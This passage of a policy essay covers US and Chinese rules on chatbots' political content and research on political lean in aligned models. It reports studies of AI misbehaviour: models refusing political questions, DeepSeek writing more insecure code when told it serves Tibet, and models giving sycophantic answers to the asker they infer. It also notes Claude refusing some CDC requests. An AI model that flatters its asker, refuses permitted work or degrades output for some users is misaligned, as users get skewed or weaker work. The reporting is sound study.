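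The Commission also sees no deception when a model refuses to produce illegal material. In a footnote that the ACLU (2026) quotes, it says reasonable consumers would not expect content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment." Developers also restrict a good deal of lawful material, which that wording does not cover. OpenAI's published guidelines, for instance, tell ChatGPT not to respond with erotica or gore. The Commission could say that users expect those refusals too, but it would then be deciding case by case which of a developer's values are normal.

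A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of those users requested or would expect, according to a summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the company's objectives depart from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

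This gives developers little guidance. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including antidiscrimination law, and finds no clear answer. The disclosure could also require a developer to say something false. Suppose a developer finds that its model rates identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name, and retrains it to stop. The developer has good reason to think the model is now more accurate, so a notice saying that the model prioritizes fairness over accuracy would be false. Yet an official who disagreed could call the developer deceptive for omitting that notice.

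### Two chatbots under ordinary deception law

The Commission's best reply to the free-speech objections is that it regulates sales claims, not opinions. Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to argue that misleading commercial statements have no First Amendment protection. Two hypothetical chatbots illustrate the limits of this argument.

The first is a voting guide whose maker advertises that it "treats both parties the same." Its system prompt tells the model to mention ethics complaints against one party's candidates and leave out those against the other's. Ordinary deception law would easily cover this, because the company made a specific claim, the instruction contradicts it, and voters who wanted a neutral guide would have chosen another. A judge can compare the advertisement with the system prompt without deciding which candidates are better, and the result would be the same if the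 parties were swapped. The company could keep selling the same chatbot if it stopped calling it neutral.

The case against the voting guide depends on having the system prompt. In 2004 the advocacy groups MoveOn.org and Common Cause asked the Commission to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced." Timothy Muris, then the chairman, refused, reasoning that nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. If the only evidence against the voting guide were an official's impression that its answers leaned one way, the case would closely resemble that petition.

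The second chatbot's developer trains it to avoid stereotypes, publishes the guidelines used in that training, and advertises the chatbot as "helpful." When a user asks for a story about a nurse and an engineer, the nurse is sometimes a man. An ordinary deception case would fail because the developer made no false claim. It would be different if the developer advertised reliable statistics and then trained the model to answer that half of American nurses are men, knowing that close to nine in ten are women.

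Under the proposed policy, the second developer is less safe from a deception claim. The Commission could infer a promise of undistorted output from the word "helpful," treat avoiding stereotypes as an aim users would not expect, and decide that guidelines on a website are not prominent enough.

The Commission's earlier AI cases are much more like the voting guide. It accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests. It also accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. So existing law can already handle a false claim of neutrality when a measurement, such as the error rate for each group, can show that it is false. The media-policy group Free Press (2026) distinguishes policing such checkable product claims from policing ideological speech. The ACLU,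 which opposes the proposal, welcomes the earlier kind of case and has itself asked the Commission to investigate a company's claims about its hiring tests.

### Whether companies made the promise

Much of the criticism is about the inferred promise. In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) supports parts of the proposal but argues that the Commission must establish that there is an implied claim rather than assume it. Under the Commission's own 1983 policy, it needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an advertisement if the meaning isn't evident from the advertisement itself. This evidence is often a survey in which people look at the advertisement and report what they think it promises.

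Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation observe that the Commission cites no survey of this kind and no complaint data. They add that the Commission's own quotations weaken its case, because "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises. Developers compete over such differences, and a customer who chooses Claude because it is "safe" has some reason to expect it to decline requests that Grok would accept. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed what the major providers tell customers and concluded that the Commission may have no viable basis for enforcement.

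Some arguments on this side are weaker. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer doubt that the Commission could prove deception, since most chatbots already carry disclosures about their output. But users can't learn a developer's aims from a warning that its chatbot can make mistakes. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites polls showing that many Americans distrust AI, but people can distrust AI in general and still rely on a particular answer, as the 90% figure suggests. Neither the polls nor that figure measures what users believe about a developer's aims, which is what the Commission would need to know.

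America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the Commission to adopt the policy "in full," according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The group says OpenAI and Anthropic programmed their models to put progressive values first and present them as neutral, and that no reasonable consumer would expect this from a product sold as useful and reliable. A company that did this while advertising neutrality would be in the same position as the voting guide. But the group has to show that the models have this bias and that the developers put it there on purpose. A bias picked up from the training text would be closer to the errors that the Commission says it will leave alone.

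The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, supports the proposal with more reservations. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls it an important step but says it overlooks foreign propaganda. Governments such as Russia's and China's publish large amounts of free material, partly so that language models will learn from it. FDD wants developers to label answers that rely heavily on hostile states' media, much as paid endorsers must disclose who pays them. Naming a source is a more factual disclosure than admitting to an ideology. But requiring such labels would extend the policy well beyond deliberate steering, because developers whose models have learned from propaganda usually did not intend it and may not know. Leah Siskind, an FDD fellow who studies foreign propaganda in AI models, told CyberScoop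 that the proposal does not address the problem "at all" and seems more concerned with which models are "woke."

CyberScoop counted more than 300 comments, most of them critical.

### Who would decide what is accurate

The three digital-rights groups argue that no neutral model exists and that "accuracy" means different things for different systems. One can check a tumor-detection model's answers against confirmed diagnoses. Accuracy is harder to define for a tool that judges job applications. For a chatbot as a whole, the groups consider the idea incoherent, just as it makes no sense to call a search engine's ranking "accurate." In the strict technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the statistical patterns of its training text, whether or not that text is true.

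The Commission can handle flagrant cases, such as an executive's email telling staff to make the model misreport crime figures, without defining a neutral model. Cases are harder to judge when the question has no agreed answer or the government disputes the answer. The groups give vaccines as an example. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that statement is not evidence-based. If a developer trains its chatbot to give the WHO's answer, the Commission could view this as protecting accuracy or suppressing it, depending on which authority it follows.

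The groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency announces that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth. Any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological objective must then change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer, and the agency decides whether the disclaimer is good enough. Courts would not tolerate this. The comparison refutes the implied-promise theory but not the narrower case against the voting guide, since a newspaper that lied to advertisers about its circulation would have no First Amendment defense either.

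The Commission may already be moving toward something like the newspaper policy. According to the Cato Institute, it warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of stories could deceive users. Cato sees the AI proposal as the same argument applied to a new product. This departs sharply from Muris's answer to the Fox petition. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) objects that the Constitution does not let the Commission become a "Federal Truth Commission." xAI would presumably agree in principle, since it told the court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is an act of expression.

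As written, the proposed policy covers hidden ideology of any kind. The three groups argue that it still favors one side, because the Commission's examples of distortion are a developer's wish to correct "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity.'" CyberScoop reports that the Commission's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of bias. Grok appears only through its own advertisement, even though Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when its answers upset him.

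A neutral rule isn't viewpoint discrimination just because the examples given for it are one-sided. But the examples are evidence of how officials intend to use the rule, and a developer who later claimed selective enforcement would certainly quote them. The groups say the government has never taken action against xAI over episodes such as Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, while President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. They also cite a $200 million Defense Department contract that xAI received after one of Grok's scandals. The contract is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the department gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similar contracts that summer.

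### The missing step in the argument against Colorado

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law even if Congress never said so. This happens when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC Act has no preemption clause, so the Commission relies on an implied conflict. It reasons that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

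Colorado's law would require deception only if it made a developer change its outputs in a way that users don't expect and also kept the developer from telling them. Colorado has never prohibited that disclosure. Its 2024 law required developers to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination, and the replacement requires notices to consumers and documentation for customers. The Commission says that a truthful disclosure may avert deception. A company that adjusted its résumé tool and prominently said so could therefore obey both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception, and Steptoe points companies to that approach.

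The revised law also probably doesn't make anyone change a model's outputs, since it dropped the duty to prevent bias. The Commission worries that a developer who fears a discrimination suit will alter its product anyway. But federal employment law creates the same fear. If retraining a hiring tool deceives customers when the vendor fears a Colorado suit, it must also deceive them when the vendor fears a federal one, and the Commission cannot repeal an act of Congress. The Commission would apparently like that law to change, since it says in a separate policy statement that disparate-impact liability shares the "legal, practical, and moral flaws" of diversity programs.

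Arnold & Porter suggests that the Commission could fall back on arguing that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to federal policy because they push developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden distortion more likely. That argument is too broad. By the same reasoning, a state law limiting the top speed of delivery vans would conflict with Section 5, because a manufacturer might be tempted to lie about how fast its vans go.

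The ACLU argues that the Commission offers no evidence that reasonable consumers are surprised when a product complies with discrimination law. It cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said AI systems should treat people fairly. The survey did not cover Americans, and nearly everyone favors fairness in the abstract. Still, it is hard to believe that an employer who buys a screening tool expects it to break the law. The ACLU also rejects the claim that discrimination laws restrict truthful speech, arguing that these laws regulate conduct.

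The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that the policy would make it deceptive to fix a tenant-screening tool that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants with similar records. The Commission would probably deny that, since the fix makes the tool more consistent and distorts nothing. But it has not said which fixes for bias would count as deceptive, and a cautious company might decide that doing less about bias is now safer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the Commission how it would ensure that efforts to prevent discrimination remain permissible. They agreed with the Commission that companies must not falsify facts in the name of fairness.

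A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so even a better argument would not give this one legal force. The digital-rights groups cite the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on open access to the internet in 2005 and tried three years later to enforce its principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010. Trump's order seems to reflect the same limit, since a separate section calls for a proposed law that would preempt state AI rules. The Federal Trade Commission could still sue a company over hidden steering and ask a court to reject state law as an excuse, but the court would interpret Section 5 for itself.

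### Missouri's letters and pressure without a lawsuit

A state official had already tried something similar. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey, a Republican, complained that chatbots had put Trump last. He suggested the companies might be violating Missouri's consumer-protection law by presenting biased answers as objective, and he demanded internal documents on how they shape their chatbots' output.

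Any ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, because people weigh speeches, appointments, allies and foreign policy differently. Bailey treated the ranking as a matter of historical fact and cited Trump's record on Israel. The Commission at least says it is looking for deliberate steering. Bailey inferred steering from an answer he disliked, so he was acting against an opinion that offended his own party, as an elected official. A Democratic attorney general could send the same letter about a chatbot that ranked Trump first.

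Letters like these can work even if no lawsuit follows. The Supreme Court ruled on this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the gun-rights group after a school shooting. According to the group, she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun organizations. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group harshly, but they may not threaten enforcement to get private companies to punish or suppress its views. An appeals court later found that Vullo was immune from the group's claim for damages.

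To use *Vullo*, a developer would have to show that a reasonable company would take the official's words as a threat. Bailey's letters come fairly close to meeting that test, because in them he named the companies, cited a law he could enforce, and objected to a political answer. He would argue that an attorney general may investigate advertising. A company that had promised unbiased answers would have a weaker case against him. The Commission's proposal does not name or threaten any particular company, so a challenge to it alone would be harder.

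The comment period closed on July 31, and in August CyberScoop reported that the Commission was still considering the policy. Developers may feel pressure even before a decision, because an investigation is expensive even if the company wins. The Commission concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw," so a cautious company will probably look to the examples the Commission chose and train its model accordingly.

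## Governments that set a model's political content: US purchasing rules and China's licensing rules

A federal agency that dislikes a chatbot's politics can buy a different one without proving that the developer deceived its customers, as the Federal Trade Commission would have to do to sue over a chatbot's hidden politics. President Trump used that freedom on July 23, 2025, when he signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government."

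US and Chinese officials have both written down what they want a model's politics to be. China's government has more leverage because a company needs its approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump told agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

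The order's account of DEI covers inaccuracies, such as distorting facts about race or sex, or changing the race of the Founding Fathers in a picture. But it also covers the "incorporation" of ideas that people can explain, defend or dispute, including critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality, systemic racism and "transgenderism." For example, psychologists disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behavior, so a truthful model would describe the disagreement. A reasonable official would accept that answer as neutral, but an unreasonable one could cite the order's list to object to it.

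Trump named no conservative idea as a dogma, and his three examples of bad AI behavior all involve race or gender. If Congress imposed the same rule on every chatbot in the country, courts would very likely call it viewpoint discrimination. Trump partly concedes this in the order, which says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market and applies only to what the government buys.

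### What vendors have to disclose

The White House budget director's memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out how agencies are to carry out the order. It came out on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI."

Every vendor of a language model has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish something like the first three. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask about any change the vendor made to comply with the rules of a non-federal government, which would include Colorado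 and China. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

Agencies should make these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. This also creates a risk for vendors under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly lies to the government about something material to payment can owe triple damages. A vendor that promises neutrality therefore takes on a liability whose size depends on how someone later defines neutrality.

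The terms apply to all new purchases. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. This criticism is fair if the aim is to catch biased models. But self-evaluation gives officials fewer chances to reward the opinions they like, so fixing this weakness could make the free-speech problem worse.

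### How the contract language changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, went further than Trump's order in the first draft of its contract clause. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma. It also prohibited vendors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments and omitted the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can see. A vendor that disclosed its model's slant would have complied with the order but violated GSA's clause.

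GSA also reserved the right to test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content," using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. A vendor that lost a contract for violating the principles would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the system. The law firm Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The firm warned that GSA might treat a company's tests for demographic bias, which some state laws encourage, as prohibited ideology.

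GSA revised the draft in June. The new version dropped the reference to DEI but kept the ban on ideological dogma (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Will (2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*) reported in August that technology companies still objected to the "unbiased AI principles."

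The final version of the GSA clause is much milder. It drops the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A vendor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped what a vendor owes for removing a system at 25% of the affected order. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA can use the clause now but plans a formal rulemaking later.

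However, the government can still test for unsolicited ideological content, and it can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Some of this testing would be unobjectionable. If an employee asks how to fill out a travel form and the model adds a paragraph on systemic racism or the evils of big government, the agency has reason to complain. But officials choose the questions, and a vendor that fails a secret test cannot find out whether the test favors one political side.

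### Why a buyer can have preferences

The First Amendment mostly leaves the government free to choose its own message. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Supreme Court let Texas refuse to issue a license plate with a Confederate flag because the plates carried the state's own message. By the same reasoning, the Social Security Administration can put a chatbot on its website that explains the president's policies without criticizing them. The agency could even require the chatbot to praise those policies, unless another law forbade it.

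A government that pays for a program can also define what the program covers. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The Court stressed that grantees could still offer such counseling separately, with other funds.

The Court turned that reservation into a limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the program. A contract that required a developer to remove the concept of unconscious bias from every chatbot it sells would have the same defect.

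Trump's order is less clear. Agencies must buy models "developed" according to the principles, and GSA's final clause refers to how a vendor trains its model. Changing that training for the government could also change the answers other customers get, much as xAI feared that Colorado's law would alter Grok's other answers.

A vendor could avoid most of this problem by selling the government a separate version. Anthropic has offered models called Claude Gov to national security agencies since March 2025. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the refusals. The order also tells the budget office to give vendors latitude and let them meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A large developer would therefore struggle to show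 that the order controls its consumer chatbot. A small company with one model and no money to train another would have a better case, though a court might blame the company's budget rather than the government.

### When refusing to buy becomes punishment

A government also may not use its contracts to punish a critic. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. Courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. That test is easier for the government to meet than the one it would face if it fined an ordinary citizen for the same remarks.

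Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how far that leniency goes. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not the politics of its answers. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on keeping two contract terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended them. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk."

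Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that this was illegal retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The main evidence was the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance," and the department's memorandum justifying the designation described the company as "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance and praised its work.

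Lin also explained why the *Umbehr* test did not apply. The government uses contractual power when it ends a contract or declines to award one. When it bars a company from every agency and tells private firms to boycott that company in work unrelated to the military, it uses sovereign power, the kind a government has over everyone. She added that the government would lose even under the lenient test. But she accepted that the department could choose any vendor it liked, and her decision did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

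Lin did not decide Anthropic's further claim that the government had discriminated by viewpoint, the question that matters most for Trump's neutrality rule. FIRE (2026) and other groups had urged her to treat Claude's design, including its safeguards, as protected speech. She based her retaliation ruling instead on what Anthropic and Amodei had said about the dispute.

In a second case, in Washington, Anthropic challenged a separate designation that Hegseth had made under a 2018 procurement security law. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.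 Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The two decisions differ in tone and cover different actions. The appeals court let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's judgment dealt with a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached the contractors' private business.

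Trump and Hegseth made Lin's task easier by announcing their motives on social media. Without such statements, if an agency suspended a chatbot for "unsolicited ideological content" a week after the developer's chief executive criticized the president, the developer would suspect retaliation but would have to prove it without seeing the test. According to Lin's opinion, the government's lawyer would not say at a hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that the law already settles the question.

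### China's test for political content

China's rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whether or not the government buys them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values," an official list of twelve terms that includes patriotism and harmony as well as democracy and freedom. Most of the constraint comes from more specific prohibitions, which bar services from generating content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity.

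The same article requires companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age, health and other traits, and to make their output more accurate. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the regulator.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a test for these duties. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight risks under the heading of core socialist values, including subversion and separatism alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. The second has nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets (five risks), violations of other people's rights such as privacy (seven), and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical information (two).

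Companies have to prepare three sets of questions and test their models on random samples from each:

| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

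The largest question bank must include at least 50 entries on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. An engineer therefore checks for sex discrimination and political dissent in the same way and with the same pass mark. Someone who saw only a company's overall score could not tell whether its model was good at avoiding racist remarks or good at avoiding criticism of the Communist Party.

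A company can't pass simply by making its model avoid politics, because the third question bank must cover China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs, and the model must answer nearly all of those questions. Since the first bank tests whether answers are acceptable, the standard forbids some political speech and also requires some, which American lawyers would call compelled speech.

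The standard also covers training data. A company must not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the full collection by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

"GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, but a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it. Officials also run their own tests in addition to using the company's results. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the regulator's staff were putting batches of questions to models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

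### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Some of this gap could come from training data, because the Chinese internet was heavily censored long before these models were trained on it. But the Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones in English, where censored sources should matter less. This suggests developers deliberately trained or filtered their models to avoid these subjects.

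Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer is misleading. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models used for comparison. The center has an obvious interest in that result, which also depends on a judgment about which narratives were misleading. Still, it agrees with what Pan and Xu found by a different method.

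Political training may also affect nonpolitical tasks. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 without the filters used on DeepSeek's website. When researchers asked for ordinary code, 19% of the results had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to react negatively to certain subjects, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had taught it to sabotage Tibetans. This is one company's test of one model, but it gives some support to xAI's worry about such side effects.

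None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2023 measures or the standard. Chinese developers already worked under older censorship laws and might have trained cautious models even without a numerical test. To measure what the test adds, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after its developer prepared for the test.

### A lost contract and a closed market

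Under the US rules, a vendor that breaks a contract term or does badly on the government's test may lose the contract and pay some of the cost of removing its product. It can still sell a chatbot with any politics to everyone else. In China, a company whose chatbot fails because of the content of its answers cannot lawfully offer it to the public. The Chinese rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. They can also affect people abroad, because a developer that publishes its model's weights exports the political training built into them.

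Officials judge the answers in both countries. Developers have more information about how to pass in China, because China's standard lists the categories, sample sizes and pass marks, while GSA may keep its benchmarks secret. But developers in China still have to guess which answers an official will find acceptable.

China's rule openly favors the government's views. Trump's order shows a political preference in its examples and its list of objectionable ideas, but GSA's final clause does not. An agency could still reintroduce that preference through its choice of test questions. Someone would then have to show that the test is biased, which is hard even when the test is public.

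The two systems differ most in their legal remedies. An American vendor can protest a contract decision or sue for retaliation, and Lin's ruling shows that a judge may block federal agencies from carrying out the president's orders. A Chinese company can sue an agency over a particular penalty, but no Chinese court can strike down the content rules for violating the freedom of speech promised in Article 35 of China's constitution.

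## Whether alignment itself has a political lean

President Trump's order on "woke AI" assumes that a developer can keep politics out of a model. If nobody can, a law that requires companies to train their models to be safe also requires them to instill somebody's politics, and critics could attack almost any rule about a model's behavior as viewpoint control.

Alignment, which happens mostly during post-training, is the work of shaping a model to behave as its developer intends. The strong claim is that any duty to align a model imposes an ideology. The weak claim is that some of the aims developers train for are politically contested. If only the weak claim is true, a state could still regulate the uncontested aims. The strong claim would rule out almost any alignment requirement, since even a rule that a model must stop when its user tells it to would count as dictating opinions.

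### The argument that a harmless, honest model must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), who approves of the lean, makes the best case for the strong claim. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest will necessarily lean left, and that researchers who treat this as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

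He starts from the fact that developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. On harmlessness, he relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that liberals judge right and wrong mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines cover harm and fairness but leave out the other three. On honesty, he says a truthful model usually has to follow the best evidence or expert consensus, which the far right rejects more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness moved models to the left. His last premise is that the lean comes from post-training rather than the raw internet text, which would make alignment the cause.

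The premise about harm isn't enough to support his conclusion because, by his own account, conservatives add values to harm and fairness without rejecting either. Two people who both want to prevent harm can disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a fetus is someone who can be harmed. Training a model to "avoid harm" doesn't settle that disagreement, and the training becomes political when a developer specifies which harms count.

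Hagendorff also says, not quite correctly, that the leading developers give their models no instruction to honor tradition. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained into its models since early 2024, including one to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. The trait applies to conversations about social change and does not put tradition above avoiding harm, but it suggests that a developer can make room for conservative values without giving up harmlessness.

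On honesty, he has a point about climate and vaccines. But expert opinion does not always favor the left. Few economists, for example, think that rent control has increased the supply of affordable housing. Parties also change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs proudly. A model that had given the same answer on tariffs for a decade would look more left-wing now than it did then.

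Hagendorff's weakest evidence is a list of findings that countries with left-led governments tend to have less inequality, lower military spending and better public health. Even if these findings are all correct, a chatbot can avoid harming its users without recommending a political party.

Hagendorff argues that aligned models necessarily lean left, but David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, calls the lean "not inevitable" in a report for the Manhattan Institute, because fairly cheap extra training can move a model left, right or to the center. Hagendorff could reply that a model pushed to the right is simply less aligned. A model that stayed harmless and honest while treating political questions evenly would refute him, and researchers can measure this, though not easily.

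### Questionnaires and who seems to be asking

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz made for people, such as the Political Compass, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Hagendorff concedes that many of these studies are poor, but he thinks a result found in so many papers must have some truth to it. That doesn't follow if they all share a flaw that could produce the result.

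In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions, depending on the model. When the asker began by identifying as a conservative Republican, the range fell to between 14% and 43%. Identifying as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

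Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the person asking the question wanted to hear. When that person gave no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked who the person was, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. The questionnaires therefore partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking.

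Models still show a political lean when users don't introduce themselves, and many users never mention their politics. But a quiz score does not predict the answers a conservative user will get. An official who wanted a certain result could also get it by adding one sentence to the test, which is a reason to worry about a government that keeps its test questions secret.

### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge ordinary answers instead of using quizzes. According to Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 assessments in total. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model seemed to them to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Polarization Research Lab's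 *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, readers saw less slant, and Republicans were slightly more interested in using the models. This counts against Hagendorff's argument, because an instruction reduced the lean without removing the safety training.

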